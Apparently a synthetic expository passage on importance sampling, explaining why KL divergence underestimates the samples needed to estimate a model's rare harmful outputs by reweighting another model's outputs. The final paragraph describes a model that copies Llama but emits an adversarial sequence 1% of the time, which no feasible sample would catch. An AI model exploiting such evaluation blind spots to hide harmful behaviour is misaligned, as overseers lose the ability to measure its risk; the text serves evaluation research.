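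Suppose P tosses 100 fair coins and Q tosses 100 coins that land heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which suggests that about 3,700 samples are needed. In such a small system, though, the log ratio varies enough to make this number uncertain by a factor of about 50 either way. The usual calculation, based on the variance of the estimate, gives 2.8 million.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that the usual check on such estimates is unreliable. People often estimate the variance from the same sample and stop when it is small. But before the important outputs appear, all the weights are tiny, so the estimated variance is small too. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every P and Q, by which the estimate will very probably have passed this check.

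They suggest instead checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples. If it is below 1%, say, the sample is probably big enough. They give an example in which this check is also misleading. P is uniform over N outputs, and Q gives just over half its probability to one of them and spreads the rest evenly. Until that output appears in the sample, every weight is exactly 1/2 and the check passes. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an effective sample size based on how far the weights are from equal, which would be misleading in the same example.

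Estimating Q(harm) when harm is rare takes more samples from P than the divergence between P and Q suggests. The number needed to estimate it to within a small percentage of its value depends on the divergence from P to Q's harmful outputs alone, which is at least ln(1/h). In the running example, this means well over 10,000 samples, even if Q is identical to P.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rule of thumb with an exact condition. As the problem gets harder, the ratio of an event's estimated probability to its true probability approaches 1 exactly when n grows faster than the typical weight of an output from Q within that event. This typical weight can be very different from the one KL divergence suggests, because KL divergence is an average of log ratios and a few enormous ones can dominate it.

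A model that writes Kwa and colleagues' adversarial sequence 1% of the time, and otherwise copies Llama, has a KL divergence from Llama of about 13.34 nats. This suggests that estimating the model's behaviour by reweighting Llama's outputs would take about 620,000 samples. A thousand samples describe the other 99% of its behaviour well, but no feasible number would include the adversarial sequence. If that sequence were harmful, the estimate would miss a 1% chance of harm.
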